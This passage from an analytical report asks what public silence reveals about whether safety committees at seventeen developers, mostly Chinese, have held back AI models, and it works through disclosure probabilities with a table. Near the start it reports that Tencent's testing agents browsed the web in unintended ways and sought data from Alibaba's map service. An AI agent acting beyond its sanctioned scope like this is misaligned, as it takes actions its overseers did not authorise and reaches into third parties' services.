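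Tencent's experience with its AI agents shows another reason some embarrassing events become public. In October 2026 the company disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways, according to Sunil and Baptista. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said its own review found no deliberate targeting, and it promised stronger controls.

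Tencent had a reason to give its own account because the agents had left traces outside the company. A model that a committee blocks before launch leaves none, so the developer can release the next version without ever mentioning the blocked one.

The political cost could be higher still. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (2026) describes three hypothetical futures for a Chinese model as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos:

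- The developer releases it with little government intervention.
- Ministries get access before selected companies, and consumers get limited access later.
- The model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours.

A company that announced it had stopped such a model would reveal the model's existence to the government and foreign intelligence agencies. Officials might then want to use the model, restrict it or both. If the public later heard a rumour about it, they would find it almost impossible to distinguish the safety body's refusal from a government order to keep the model secret.

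### How much the silence proves

No named safety body at any of the seventeen developers is publicly known to have stopped or postponed a model. How much we can infer from this depends on how often outsiders would hear about such a decision.

Suppose, for illustration, that the safety bodies at 50 of 100 developers have held back a model. If a hold becomes public 20% of the time, outsiders hear about ten of the 50. They hear nothing about the other 40, or about the 50 developers that never held anything back. Of these 90 developers, 40 have held back a model, or about 44%. Hearing nothing about a developer therefore lowers the probability that its safety body held back a model only from 50% to 44%.

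Now suppose that a hold becomes public 90% of the time. Outsiders learn of 45 of the 50 holds, and the other five developers stay silent. Among the 55 silent developers, five have held back a model, or about 9%. Silence is much stronger evidence here that a developer has not held back a model, because a hold would probably have come to light.

If the starting probability of a hold is p and the chance that a hold becomes public is d, the probability of a hold when none has been reported is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). The formula assumes that no company falsely claims to have held back a model. The table gives the result for three values of p.

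| Probability of a hold before considering the silence | After silence, if 20% of holds become public | After silence, if 90% of holds become public |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 29% |

When disclosure is rare, people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. Someone who thinks safety bodies are powerless and someone who thinks they often intervene can both reasonably keep their opinions.

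Nobody knows how often developers disclose holds. Chinese developers published specific safety results for 3.6% of the releases that SemiAnalysis counted. Admitting a hold is probably harder than publishing a test result, so the disclosure rate for holds could be just as low. If it were 3.6%, the absence of a disclosure would lower a 50% estimate that a hold had occurred only to about 49%.

If each of the seventeen developers had a 50% chance of a hold, and each hold had a 90% chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none would be about one in 26,000. If the chance of a hold becoming public were 20%, that probability would be about 17%, and if it were 3.6%, about 73%. So holds are very unlikely to be both common and usually made public, but the silence cannot show whether they are rare or well hidden.

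These figures treat the companies as independent, which they are not. Several of the Chinese developers deal with the same ministries, and one official who prefers discretion could keep them all quiet. The silence of seventeen companies is therefore weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests.

A similar problem arises with repeated holds at one company. If a committee had blocked five models, and each hold had a separate 20% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be only 33%. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that the committee was this active would then lower that estimate to about 25% after hearing of no holds. But if the company had a firm policy of never discussing blocked models, additional holds would not make disclosure more likely.

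DeepSeek's promise to publish a model card with every release could raise the disclosure rate for holds in which the company hosts a model but keeps its weights private. If 60% of those holds became public, a reader who initially saw a 50% chance that one had occurred would lower that estimate to about 29% after finding no disclosure. The disclosure rate may stay close to zero for models that the committee stops before DeepSeek hosts them.
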